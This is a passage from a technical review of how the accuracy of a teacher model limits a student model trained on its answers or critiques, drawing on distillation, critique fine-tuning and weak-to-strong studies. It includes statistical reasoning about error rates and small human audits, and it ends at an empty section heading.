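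Asking the same model several times helps only with random errors. On the Omni-MATH part of ProcessBench, QwQ-32B-Preview had an F1 of 34.6% when it answered once, always choosing the most probable next token. When Zheng and colleagues sampled eight answers and took the majority verdict, its F1 rose to 61.3%. Part of that gain may come from sampling tokens instead of always choosing the most probable one. The same switch to majority voting raised Qwen2.5-72B's F1 only from 48.8% to 52.2%, and Llama-3.3-70B's from 41.3% to 43.0%, presumably because their mistakes were more consistent from one answer to the next.

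Different models should have less in common. *Training Language Models to Critique with Multi-Agent Feedback* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes MultiCritique, a data pipeline built on this idea. The pipeline used 11 models to produce answers of high, middling and low quality to about 10,700 requests, covering 123 kinds of task. Four critics then assessed each answer: GPT-4, Claude-1-instant, Qwen-1.5-72B and InternLM2-20B. Each critic listed separate flaws, giving the location, a description, a suggested fix and the severity for each.

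Pooling such lists catches more real flaws but also collects more invented ones. If each of four critics independently notices a given flaw 60% of the time, at least one of them notices it 97% of the time. But if each has a 10% chance of inventing a flaw in a sound passage, the pool contains an invented flaw 34% of the time. Keeping only flaws that at least three critics report reduces false alarms to well under 1%, assuming the critics invent the same flaw, but it also reduces the chance of catching a real flaw to 48%, below a single critic's 60%.

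Lan and colleagues used GPT-4 instead of a vote to check the critiques. GPT-4 read all four lists, sorted each reported flaw into one of seven quality categories, and wrote a final critique that kept the accurate points and dropped or changed the others. The critics could not see each other's work because, in early trials, other models' critiques easily swayed a model's own.

This procedure helps when GPT-4 overlooks a flaw but recognises it once another model points it out. It doesn't help much when GPT-4 is wrong about the subject, because GPT-4 can then delete another model's valid objection or keep its own bad one. The data is still limited by how accurately GPT-4 judges criticisms, though not by its ability to come up with them.

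The pooled data produced good critics. Lan and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on it, first by supervised fine-tuning and then by reinforcement learning. The model had an F1 of 75.7% on CriticBench, which tests critiques on various reasoning tasks but labels only the correctness of final answers. GPT-4 scored 78.8%, and other models with 7 to 13 billion parameters averaged 55.6%. The fine-tuning data also gave better results than existing critique datasets that were more than three and eight times as large. The panel accounts for only part of this, because the critics also received a task description, a list of criteria and, except in mathematics and programming, a model answer, and tests without this material showed that it helped.

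### Testing a critique by the revisions it produces

Lan and colleagues didn't fully trust GPT-4's grades of critiques, so they also checked how much each critique helped models revise an answer. For the reinforcement learning stage, they needed pairs of critiques of the same answer, one better and one worse, which they chose using GPT-4's grades. Four 7-billion-parameter models each revised the answer eight times using each critique, giving 32 revisions per critique. A separate scoring model rated the revisions, except in mathematics, where the researchers compared the final answers with the known ones. They kept a pair only if the supposedly better critique led to better revisions on average, which left 19,700 pairs.

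This test catches fluent critiques that mislead the reader. Some revisers would fix the answer without any critique, which would make a critique tested alone look more helpful than it is. Comparing two critiques of the same answer deals with this problem because both benefit equally.

A critique that states the right answer would do very well on this test even if its diagnosis were nonsense. A sound critique can fail if the revisers are too weak to act on it, as often happened with GPT-6 Astra's repairs on Humanity's Last Exam. Chance also affects the result, because if revisers succeed about half the time, 32 revisions measure a critique's success rate only to within about 17 percentage points. Lan and colleagues required no minimum difference between the two averages, so some close pairs will have passed by chance.

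### What a small human audit can prove

The most direct check is for people to read the critiques and corrections. But careful reading is slow, and the samples are often tiny.

An and colleagues found four poor corrections in a sample of 50, which is consistent with a true rate of about 3% to 19%. Ten in 50 would be consistent with a true rate of about 11% to 33%. That is a sample error rate of 20%, the same rate that Wang and colleagues give for the critiques in *Critique Fine-Tuning*. Even if an audit of 50 items found no errors, the true error rate could be as high as about 7%.

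These audits are also too small to rank teachers. In Zhu and colleagues' sample, DeepSeek-V3.2 misplaced the first error in six of 50 corrections, which is consistent with a true error rate between 6% and 24%. That range overlaps almost completely with GPT-4's, and the two audits also differed in their problems and grading. Even if two teachers were tested on the same problems and one produced four bad items and the other ten, the result would only suggest a difference in accuracy. To estimate an error rate near 8% to within two percentage points, a developer would have to read about 700 items.

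Checking more items doesn't help if the checkers misjudge them. Zheng and colleagues gave each solution to three annotators, and added up to two more until three agreed. They discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three of the five agreed. Among the faulty solutions that remained, the first three annotators had all agreed on 67% of those from GSM8K but only 48% of those from Omni-MATH. Although the annotators had passed an exam and a tutorial, they hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve a problem, so the researchers gave them reference solutions. An auditor working alone, without a reference solution, would presumably miss many errors on olympiad problems.

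Researchers can also use existing human judgements to filter critiques. In *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) started from pairs of answers in which people had marked the better one. They had a Llama model write several critiques of each answer, each with a score from 1 to 10, and kept a pair only if the answer that people preferred had the higher average score. The same model then either merged the remaining critiques into one or graded them so that the researchers could keep the best. They used these critiques to train a reward model (a model that scores answers), which was 3.7% to 7.3% more accurate than standard reward models and models prompted to judge answers.

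This is quite a weak filter for critiques. A set of critiques whose scores are unrelated to the quality of the answers would still rank the pair correctly about half the time, so passing the filter at most doubles the odds that the critiques are informative, compared with a factor of 10 in the outcome check example. The filter also doesn't check whether a critique gave the right reason for a low score. The model that wrote the critiques does examine the reasons later, during merging or grading, but it may well approve its own misconceptions.

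For mathematics, Yu and colleagues did not need human preferences. They treated solutions with right answers as better than solutions with wrong answers, so their filter for the math data is a kind of outcome check.

### Judging work without an answer key

For some work, experts disagree about what is good. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models could judge proposals for AI safety research. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

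Before discussion, two researchers comparing the same pair of proposals preferred the same one only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. After discussion, agreement was 49% across all judgements and 68% among those in which the researcher reported strong confidence. For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept confident judgements where the two scores differed by at least two points, and limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs. They estimate that other experienced researchers would agree with the labels on these pairs 77% of the time.

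Anthropic's Fable 5 scored highest, at 60%, but got only 48% when set to think briefly. The other 18 models scored close to chance, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest on general tasks. With 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points, so Fable 5's top score is only narrowly above chance and the ranking of the others is unreliable.

Some of the models' mistakes were systematic. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Asking in both orders, as Baig and colleagues did, can partly average out this effect.

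The models also had a second bias: they gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the research question, although they were told not to focus on this. Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions. Its overall score of 60% implies that it got only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs right, where both proposals answered the same question. That is well below chance, so it tended to prefer the proposal that the experts had rated lower. Removing the question from the prompt raised models' accuracy on these same-question pairs by 17 points. Eighteen pairs is a very small sample, but this bias is more worrying than the first for checking corrections, because a judge that compares an answer with its correction is always comparing two responses to the same request.

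A judge with this accuracy would be a poor filter for the teacher's revisions. Suppose 60% of the revisions are real improvements, and a developer keeps a revision whenever the judge prefers it to the original. If the judge is right 60% of the time, its preference multiplies the odds that a revision is an improvement by only 1.5, so 69% of the kept revisions are improvements. If the judge matched the experts' 77% accuracy, 83% of the kept revisions would be improvements.

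The 77% is a rough estimate. For many pairs no other researcher had scored both proposals, so Baig and colleagues sometimes combined scores from two different people. On the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%. Both figures come from pairs chosen because the preference was clear. On ordinary proposals, where agreement began at 53%, asking one expert to check a model's judgement would prove very little. For the same reason, an agreement rate such as the 78.9% for Hu and colleagues' critic is hard to interpret without knowing how often people agree with each other on the same items.

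One reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the researchers nor the models had a fair chance to judge the proposals. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and the models used few tokens and couldn't search the web. Ten minutes seems short for judging whether a research plan would work, and both people and models might agree more if they had longer. Agreeing with experts also doesn't make a judgment right, because the labels record which proposal the researchers preferred, not which would have produced better research.

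Models do much better when they can find out whether they were right. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research tasks with measurable scores. The model chose the experiments and interpreted the results, and a fixed coding agent ran them. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half the computing time of the best human expert on each task to reach the same score, although the estimate of its advantage is imprecise, ranging from 1.15 to 4.37 times. The comparison with the TASTE test is imperfect, because designing experiments is a different skill from comparing proposals and Opus 5.5 is newer than the models in that test. But in TasteVal the model could see when an idea led to a bad result and learn from it, whereas a model comparing proposals doesn't find out when it has preferred the wrong one.

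## Why the teacher's accuracy limits the student, and when it does not

Checks rarely remove every mistake, so the student usually trains on some wrong answers. How much these answers limit the student depends on how closely it learns to copy the teacher and whether the teacher keeps making the same mistakes.

### Accuracy and disagreement

Suppose a teacher and a student answer the same problems, each with one right answer, and their answers differ on a share d of them. Where they give the same answer, both are right or both are wrong, so only the problems they disagree on can separate their scores. Therefore

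|student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy| ≤ d.

If the teacher is right 80% of the time and d is 5%, the student's accuracy is between 75% and 85%. A perfect copy has d = 0 and scores exactly 80%. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) derives a similar result for numerical predictions, where a student that imitates the teacher perfectly has exactly the teacher's error. For models that sample their answers, the inequality still holds if d is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' probabilities for each answer.

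The student's gain over the teacher is the share of problems that only the student gets right, minus the share that only the teacher gets right. In the example, the teacher is right on 80% of problems, and a student that changes 5% of the answers reaches 85% only if every change corrects a teacher error. If the student makes those changes at random, its accuracy falls, because it spoils about 4% of the answers and fixes at most about 1%.

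The inequality compares answers, so it matters most when the student learns to write the teacher's corrections. Training on critiques pushes the student less directly towards the teacher's answers. In *Critique Fine-Tuning*, some students beat GPT-4o, which wrote their critiques, on some tests.

Li and He (2026), in *On the Generalization of Knowledge Distillation*, prove a related result about the generalisation gap, which is how much worse a model does on new data than on its training data. Their upper bound on the student's gap is the teacher's gap plus σ√(2K), where K measures how far the two training processes diverge and σ measures how much the teacher's gap varies. Their lower bound means that when the teacher's gap is large, the student's can be much smaller only if K is large. A small gap doesn't mean high accuracy, though, since a model that is wrong 40% of the time on both training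 data and new data has no gap.

### Random and systematic errors

Two teachers with the same accuracy can have very different effects on a student. One teacher might make random errors, giving the right answer 60% of the time on every problem and each of four wrong answers 10% of the time. Another might make systematic errors, always giving the right answer on 60% of the problems and always repeating the same wrong answer on each of the rest.

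| | Teacher with random errors | Teacher with systematic errors |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the training data | 60% | 60% |
| Student that reproduces the teacher's mix of answers | 60% | 60% |
| Student that learns the commonest answer to each problem | 100% | 60% |

Supervised fine-tuning pushes the student toward the middle row, because the loss is lowest when the student gives each answer the same probability as the teacher does. But developers can sharpen these probabilities when they use the model by lowering the temperature, τ, a setting in most systems that raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. A student that has learned the random-error teacher's probabilities is right 60% of the time at τ = 1, 90% at τ = 0.5 and 99.7% at τ = 0.25. Temperature has no effect with the systematic-error teacher, because the student has learned only one answer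 to each problem.

Random errors can be very frequent without misleading such a student. If a teacher answers each problem correctly only 20% of the time but gives each of 80 wrong answers 1% of the time, its most common answer is still right on every problem. Research on learning from noisy labels builds on the same idea. *Prediction-Only Distillation in Linear and Logistic Regression* (Dang, Patil and Rinaldo, 2026) summarises earlier work on classification in which students trained only on a teacher's probabilities tolerated more label noise than the teacher and could be more accurate.

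The 100% in the table assumes that the student sees enough answers to tell which is most common. With five answers per problem from the random-error teacher, the most common answer is right about 84% of the time if ties are broken at random. With one answer per problem, the student has to pool what it learns from similar problems. Long solutions add a difficulty, because sampling at low temperature picks the most common next token, which doesn't always lead to the most common final answer.

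The comparison in the table is also a little unfair to the teacher, because the student beats only the teacher's single answers. The majority vote over many samples from the random-error teacher would be right on every problem too. The student has learned to match that vote in one attempt.

### How random language models' errors are

Real models make both kinds of error. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) sampled each of three models 16 times on each of 150 questions. The most common answer was right 78.4% of the time, so a student that learned it perfectly would still get more than a fifth of the questions wrong. In 57% of the cases where the most common answer was wrong, none of the 16 answers was right. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines a systematic error more strictly, as one where the model's most probable answer is wrong and 15 further samples all mean the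 same thing.

Learning the most common answer can also do harm. If the right answer to a problem has a probability of 30% and one wrong answer has 40%, voting over enough samples cuts the chance of being right to almost zero. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) measured this on 198 hard science problems with two small models, a Qwen and a Llama. Voting lowered the chance of being right on 57% of the problems for Qwen and 66% for Llama. Overall accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because a few large gains outweighed the many losses.

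A better teacher's errors may be less random. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) compared models that reason at length before answering with models that don't. The reasoning models made fewer errors, but their errors fell on fewer different wrong answers, and the set of problems that a vote could decide was 2.7 times smaller. So as teachers improve, the student may copy a larger share of their remaining mistakes.

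### Learning from many teachers

Using several teachers can make systematic errors look random if the teachers make different ones. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) worked out when a model that imitates many experts can outperform all of them. They assume that every expert answers the same kinds of problems equally often and that the student has unlimited data. A student that reproduces the mix of the experts' answers then scores their average, so it can't beat the best expert. It can do so at low temperature, because it then in effect takes a majority vote among the experts.

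In one experiment, small models learned chess from the moves of human games on Lichess, without being told the rules. One model saw only games by players rated up to 1,000, and another saw only games by players rated up to 1,300. At a sampling temperature close to zero, both played at a rating of about 1,500. For the 1,000-rated model, lowering the temperature from 1 raised the share of moves that matched a strong chess program's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. Most of the benefit came from a few positions, presumably ones where individual players blunder in different ways.

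A third model, trained on games by players rated up to 1,500, didn't surpass them. Zhang and colleagues think this is because the players' moves were too alike. They did find less variety in that dataset, but a comparison of only three datasets is weak evidence. They also point out that removing errors in this way doesn't show that a model can find moves that no expert would.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues controlled the errors in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, on paragraphs that simulated experts wrote about invented facts. Each expert knew 20% of the facts and held a fixed false belief about each of the other facts, so a student trained on one expert would have copied its false beliefs. But the experts held different false beliefs, and a student trained on 100 experts answered more than 80% of the questions correctly at temperature 0.

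Abreu and colleagues describe two other ways a student can outperform the experts it learns from. First, if experts write mostly about what they know, the student can learn each topic from those who are right about it. An outcome check has a similar effect with a single teacher, because it removes the teacher's wrong answers. Second, the student can combine facts from different experts when no single expert knows them all. For example, one expert may know who founded a company and another may know where that person was born.

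Language models are much more alike than these simulated experts. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used questions with three wrong options, so two models guessing at random would agree on a third of the questions they both got wrong. Real models agreed much more often, up to 97% for two closely related Llama models, and more accurate models tended to agree more. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, less often than the best single model (90.5%), although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

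Adding more teachers doesn't solve this. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that if the votes have a correlation of γ, any number of them steadies the result no more than 1/γ independent votes would. With a correlation of 0.25, 100 teachers are no better than four independent ones. If most of the teachers share a misconception about a problem, the vote stays wrong however many take part.

### Errors the student cannot copy

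A student can also improve on a teacher because it is unable to copy some of the teacher's mistakes. In an experiment at OpenAI in 2023, GPT-4 trained on labels from the much weaker GPT-2 and became more accurate than GPT-2, though less accurate than when it trained on true labels. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, set out to explain this result. They call the student's remaining disagreement with the teacher its misfit, and prove that

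student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit,

where error and misfit are both average squared differences.

Suppose the truth is a straight line and the student can only draw straight lines. The teacher's predictions have an average squared error of 10, of which 6 comes from too steep a slope and 4 from random wiggles around that slope. The best-fitting student copies the slope but can't reproduce the wiggles, so its error is 6 and its misfit to the teacher's predictions is 4.

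The proof is geometric. Training moves the student to the point closest to the teacher within the set of functions the student can learn. Suppose that set includes the truth and is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two functions in the set is also in the set. Then the lines from the student to the teacher and from the student to the truth meet at a right angle or wider. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from the teacher to the truth is at least the squared distance from the student to the teacher plus the squared distance from the student to the truth.

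The inequality earlier in this section only limits how far disagreement can take a student in either direction. Under the assumptions here, all of the disagreement helps. Training only the last layer of a network for a numerical prediction gives a convex set, but training all of a language model's parameters on text doesn't. The proof also doesn't cover the loss that language models use. More importantly, a large model has enough capacity to memorise most of its teacher's wrong answers, and as it does so, the misfit and the guaranteed gain both shrink towards zero. Charikar and colleagues also prove a version for limited data and for students that can only come close to the truth, but it still needs a convex set.

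In *What Makes a Strong Model?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish the mistakes a student inherits from those it filters out. They study linear regression, in which the teacher learns from true labels and the student from the teacher's predictions. The teacher has a blind spot when it can't represent something that affects the answer but the student can. For example, if a teacher predicts house prices from size alone, and size is uncorrelated with location, its student won't learn to use location even if it could represent it. Even with unlimited data, the student stays worse than one trained on true labels, by an amount that depends on how much of the true answer lies in the teacher's blind spot.

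The teacher also makes errors because it saw a limited sample. The student inherits these errors in full for the patterns it has learned, but only a small fraction for the patterns it hasn't. If the task depends on only a few patterns and both models can represent it, the student becomes more accurate than the teacher once it has enough of the teacher's predictions to learn from. Training for too long makes the student learn more of the teacher's errors, so stopping early gives the best student.

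Wu and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning a language model behaves roughly like a linear model of this kind. But their student starts from zero, whereas a language model starts with a great deal of knowledge. That knowledge may include what its teacher misses, and training could then erase it.

### Where the student should disagree

Without knowing the correct answers, a developer can measure how much two models disagree but can't tell which is right. Dang and colleagues show how much this matters in ridge regression, a kind of linear regression that penalises large coefficients. They train a student on the teacher's predictions for new data, then combine the two models' predictions, giving the student a weight of w and the teacher 1 − w. With the best weight, the combination beats the teacher for almost any strengths of the two models' penalties.

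Let R be the teacher's average squared error and C the average product of the two models' errors, which is high if they tend to make the same mistakes. Let D be the average squared difference between their predictions. The best weight on the student's predictions is (R − C)/D, which lowers the error from R by (R − C)²/D. If R is 10, the student's error is 11 and C is 8, then D is 10 + 11 − 16 = 5, the best weight is 0.4, and the error falls to 9.2. So a student slightly worse than its teacher can still help correct it.

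But only D can be measured from unlabelled data. If C is larger than R, the best weight is negative, so the combination should move away from the student. Dang and colleagues prove that the teacher's predictions on unlabelled data don't determine this weight, and that a small set of true labels is enough to estimate it.

Feng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Following the Teacher's Footsteps*, also rely on true labels. They divide a task into a part where the student does better and a part where the teacher does. The student surpasses the teacher overall if its lead on its own part is larger than the teacher's lead on the rest. This is mostly arithmetic, like the earlier subtraction of spoiled answers from fixed ones, but it led to a practical method. For each training example, they compared how well a fine-tuned student and a fine-tuned teacher predicted the true answer. They then trained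 a new student mainly on the teacher's probabilities where the teacher had done better, and mainly on the true answer where the student had.

One study tested a 3-billion-parameter Llama student with an 8-billion-parameter teacher on six medical tasks in English and Japanese. The student clearly beat the teacher on only one, finding medical terms in Japanese text, where it scored 71.1% against the teacher's 66.7% on the stricter of two measures. Training on the true answers alone had given the student 53.3%, so it also needed the teacher to reach the higher score. On two sets of medical questions, the student scored two to three points below the teacher.

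### Passing the teacher and falling back

A language model can outperform its teacher without any true labels, at least for a while. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Teacher*, used on-policy distillation, in which the student attempts tasks itself and training moves its probability for each next token towards the teacher's. The tasks took multiple steps and were set in simulated homes, online shops and science laboratories. A small Gemma model learned from a 31-billion-parameter teacher, and a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model learned from a 27-billion-parameter teacher. The table gives success rates in percent. The last column is for a variant of the training that uses information about which attempts succeeded.

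| Student and tasks | Teacher | Student before training | Student at its best | Student at the end | End, with successes protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, household | 68.9 | 16.5 | 82.8 | 73.7 | 88.9 |
| Gemma, shopping | 38.0 | 27.3 | 44.3 | 40.5 | 48.1 |
| Gemma, science | 61.1 | 22.6 | 53.9 | 53.9 | 61.7 |
| Qwen, household | 80.0 | 11.6 | 86.1 | 80.7 | 91.0 |
| Qwen, shopping | 34.1 | 7.9 | 44.0 | 38.0 | 50.3 |
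| Qwen, science | 42.4 | 6.1 | 44.4 | 41.3 | 55.9 |

With ordinary training, the student passed its teacher in five of the six cases and then lost much or all of its lead. Zhong and colleagues call this overshoot. They used the test results to pick the best points in training, so those figures are probably slightly too high, but chance is unlikely to explain a 14-point lead.

A simple model can explain how a student temporarily outperforms its teacher. In this model, a task needs two correct decisions. The teacher gets each right 83% of the time, so it succeeds 0.83 × 0.83 = 68.9% of the time. The student starts at 99% on one decision and 10% on the other, so it succeeds 9.9% of the time. If training improves the weak decision before it worsens the strong one, the student's accuracy is about 99% and 83% for a while, and it succeeds 82% of the time. Then the strong decision also falls towards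 83%, and the student ends at the teacher's 68.9%. Its imitation loss falls the whole time, so the loss can't be used to identify when the student is at its best.

The simple model produces overshoot if the student starts better than the teacher at one decision and training repairs its weakness faster than it erodes its strength. In the example, repair was 40 times faster, a figure Zhong and colleagues chose for illustration. A student that starts no better than the teacher at either decision never overshoots in the model. The model also predicts that the student will return completely to the teacher's level, but the real students finished slightly ahead in four of the six cases.

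Both processes appeared in individual tasks. In one, the Qwen student had to heat an apple. By the 15th update, training had raised its probability of going to the microwave from almost zero to 87%. But its probability of then choosing the correct action, "heat apple", fell from 82% to 58%, because the teacher gave that action only 8%. The training lowers the probability of any action that the student rates as more likely than the teacher does, even if the attempt succeeds.

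To test the explanation, they withheld the teacher's signal on an action if the attempt had succeeded and the teacher rated the action lower than the student did. This alone raised the Gemma student's final score on household tasks from 73.7% to 87.0%. They also added a penalty when the probability of such an action fell below 50%, which gave the results in the last column. This test is better evidence than the individual tasks because it changes the supposed cause and the decline largely disappears.

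The students surpassed their teachers partly because, even without a reward in ordinary training, they kept useful choices of their own long enough to combine them with the teacher's corrections. Prior knowledge doesn't seem to fully explain this. When Zhong and colleagues traced the choices that their variant protected in the Gemma student, the median probability before training was only 0.2%, so the student had acquired most of them during training.

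Using the overshoot, though, requires outside information about which attempts succeeded, so that a developer can either stop at the right moment or protect the right choices. The success signal wasn't enough by itself, since the variant beat reinforcement learning with the same signal by an average of 5.5 points for the Qwen student.

### An 8B student ahead of a 30B teacher

In *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned*, Fang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) report that a student model outscored its teacher in mathematics without being rewarded for correct answers. The student, Qwen3-8B, improved from 37.03% to 76.11% on average across six benchmarks, while the teacher, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, scored 73.82%. Ordinary on-policy distillation raised the same student to 65.74%.

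Fang and colleagues observed that much of the teacher's signal concerns style. In a smaller student's solutions, the teacher and student disagreed 3.5 times as strongly on wording and formatting tokens as on mathematical ones. Much of ordinary distillation therefore trains the student to sound like the teacher.

The SD-OPD method compares the student with its base model, the version that existed before its developers trained it to follow instructions and reason. The difference shows which tokens the later training made more or less likely. Words such as "suppose", "try" and "strategy", which tend to open a new line of reasoning, became more likely. SD-OPD strengthens these changes, but only where the teacher's signal points the same way. The teacher's signal sets the direction of each step, while the size depends on how the student has changed from its base model. The method repeats the comparison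 in every round, so it also builds on what the student has just learned.

Both parts were necessary in tests with a 1.7-billion-parameter student. When the teacher had no influence on direction, the student's accuracy fell to zero on every benchmark, and its answers were at most 13 tokens long. When Fang and colleagues measured the changes only once, at the start, the student scored 34.47%, compared with 52.64% for the full method and 42.87% for ordinary distillation.

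The extra gain seems to have come mainly from abilities the student already had. Qwen3 models can also answer in a "thinking" mode with long reasoning, which was switched off for the tests. The starting score of 37% therefore probably understates what the 8B student could do, and the training may have taught it to use its longer reasoning in the ordinary mode. If so, the student didn't have to learn from the teacher how to solve the problems the teacher got wrong.

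The student's lead over the teacher also depends on how the scores are averaged. The average gives a competition with 30 problems the same weight as a benchmark with 500. If all 660 problems counted equally, the teacher would be slightly ahead, at 89.8% to 89.0%. The student did lead by 66% to 63% on the 120 hardest problems, which came from three years of the AIME competition and one year of a similar contest. In the other four pairings of teacher and student, the student's average was 3 to 21 points below the teacher's. The improvement over ordinary distillation was much more consistent, appearing on every benchmark in all five pairings.

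### Which readings of the quality bound survive

The teacher's accuracy still limits the accuracy of unfiltered training data. But data that is 60% right can produce a student that is always right or one that is right 60% of the time, depending on how often the teacher repeats the same mistakes, so a developer needs to know that too. A developer who has a reference answer could measure this by sampling several of the teacher's answers to the same problem.

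The teacher also still limits which problems the data covers, although the student may solve the missing ones by other means. At their best, both of Zhong and colleagues' student models solved 57% of the household tasks that their teachers usually failed.

The teacher's accuracy does not generally cap the student's final ability. It does for a student that copies its teacher completely. A cap is also reasonable to expect for a student that knows little about the subject and learns from a single teacher without any outside check, but it is then set by the accuracy of the teacher's most common answer, which can be well above that of a single attempt. Most current language models trained as students already know a good deal before they receive the teacher's feedback, so the teacher's score is a poor guide to their final ability.

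## What flawed critiques do to the student's training

How much a false critique harms the student depends on whether the student learns to write it or only reads it while learning to write the correction. In reinforcement learning, the student may get a score with no explanation.

### Learning to write critiques that are often wrong

For *Critique Fine-Tuning*, Wang and colleagues took 50,000 questions and answers from WebInstruct, a collection drawn from educational and quiz websites. Language models had extracted and tidied the answers, and more than half were wrong. GPT-4o wrote a critique of each answer, and the students learned to reproduce the critiques. The researchers read 50 of the critiques and found that in about 20%, GPT-4o had missed errors, faulted correct steps or explained things imprecisely.

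GPT-4o may also have been too lenient. It judged about 56% of the answers correct, although the researchers say more than half were wrong. If both figures are right, at least six of every 100 answers were wrong but approved by GPT-4o.

The table shows how one student, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, scored after training on different sets of 50,000 items each. Scores are in percent, and the average covers six mathematics tests.

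| Text the student learned to write | Average | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained student) | 37.8 | 91.6 |
| The original answers | 35.1 | 77.4 |
| Answers that GPT-4o judged correct | 40.4 | 78.8 |
| GPT-4o's own answers | 50.4 | 90.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini's critiques | 52.0 | 84.5 |
| GPT-4o's critiques | 57.1 | 90.9 |

Training the student to copy the original answers made it worse, while training it to critique the same answers raised its average by 19 points. So wrong answers did little harm when the student read them instead of imitating them.

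The student also learned to imitate the critiques, many of which had faults. They still helped, probably in part because a faulty critique contains a lot of sound mathematics. If GPT-4o misjudged Step 3 of the marble solution but explained Steps 1 and 2 properly, training would reinforce the good explanations along with the bad one. Training on the critiques scored 6.7 points higher than training on GPT-4o's own answers, which is the most useful comparison because the same fallible teacher wrote both sets. Length explains little of this difference, since training on a set of shorter critiques still averaged 55.2.

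Replacing GPT-4o with the weaker GPT-4o-mini lowered the student's score by 5.1 points, but the student still did slightly better than one trained to imitate GPT-4o's answers. On GSM8K, however, training on GPT-4o-mini's critiques left the student 7 points below its untrained score. That is about 94 of the 1,319 problems, far too many to be chance. We can't tell whether false critiques caused this, because Wang and colleagues give no error rate for GPT-4o-mini, and its critiques may also have been less detailed.

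The trained student did not become a reliable critic either. When it critiqued and revised its own solutions at test time, it missed real errors and flagged correct work, and it did worse than when it answered without this step.

### Ahead of the teacher on 70 problems

On some tests this student outscored GPT-4o.

| Test | GPT-4o | Student before training | Student after training |
|---|---|---|---|
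| MATH | 81.1 | 55.4 | 80.2 |
| GPQA | 51.6 | 31.0 | 39.4 |
| TheoremQA | 54.7 | 37.4 | 40.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | 74.7 | 39.3 | 47.5 |
| OlympiadBench | 43.3 | 16.1 | 41.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 9.3 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| AMC23 | 47.5 | 40.0 | 67.5 |
| Average | 51.7 | 32.7 | 48.1 |

The student beats GPT-4o only on the two competitions, AIME 2024 (30 problems) and AMC23 (40 problems). Its 20-point lead on AMC23 amounts to eight problems, just small enough that it could be luck. On the other five tests, GPT-4o averages 61.1% and the student 49.8%. The table's scores are for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, but a November version wrote the critiques.

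Perhaps a fifth of the critiques this student trained on were flawed, but it still nearly matched its teacher on MATH and OlympiadBench. It remained far behind on MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects besides mathematics. The student seems more likely to have fallen behind there because it lacked knowledge than because the critiques were inaccurate, since a critique of one chemistry answer can't teach much chemistry.

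### Reading the critique without copying it

In Critique-Guided Distillation, the method of Kapusuzoglu and colleagues, the student receives the critique as input but is trained to write only the correction. A false critique might still impair the student's training, even when the correction is sound.

In the main experiment, Llama-3.3-70B taught Llama-3.1-8B with 100,000 WebInstruct questions. The student's average on five mathematics tests rose from 41.3% to 46.9%. Copying the teacher's solutions gave 43.7%, and copying its critiques gave 41.5%. Excluding AMC23 halves the lead over copying the teacher's solutions, from 3.2 points to 1.6.

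Learning to write critiques also made a student worse at following instructions, a problem that has little to do with the critiques' accuracy. After training on GPT-4o's critiques, the student's score on IFEval, which tests this skill, fell from 76.9% to 55.6%. Critique-Guided Distillation left the score almost unchanged at 76.1%.

The researchers also swapped teachers for the student Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which averaged 27.8% before training, 50.4% after training with Claude Sonnet 3.7, and 49.0% after training with the open model S1.1-32B. They take this to show that the method tolerates a weaker teacher. But Claude's lead comes from four problems, two on AMC23 and two on AIME 2024. On the three larger tests, S1.1-32B did as well or better.

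It's also doubtful that S1.1-32B was the weaker teacher in mathematics. It scored 92.9% on MATH-500, a 500-problem sample of MATH, and the paper gives no score for Claude. A second swap, with Llama-3.1-8B as the student, compared S1.1-32B with Llama-3.3-70B. The teachers averaged 78.9% and 66.3% on the five tests, but their students averaged 48.0% and 46.9%, only 1.1 points apart. On OlympiadBench, the better teacher's student scored 7 points lower than the other student. Both students scored so far below their teachers that the teachers' accuracy probably didn't limit them.

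Changing the teacher also changes the style, length and detail of the feedback, so even a large gap between students would not isolate the effect of accuracy. The swaps do suggest that how the student uses the critiques matters. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 48.9% when it learned to write GPT-4o's critiques and 42.2% when it learned to write S1.1-32B's, a drop of 6.7 points. The paper gives the second average as 46.9%, but the five scores it lists average 42.2%. The student that only read the critiques lost 1.4 points when its teacher was changed, though that comparison used a different pair of teachers.

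### Vague and irrelevant critiques

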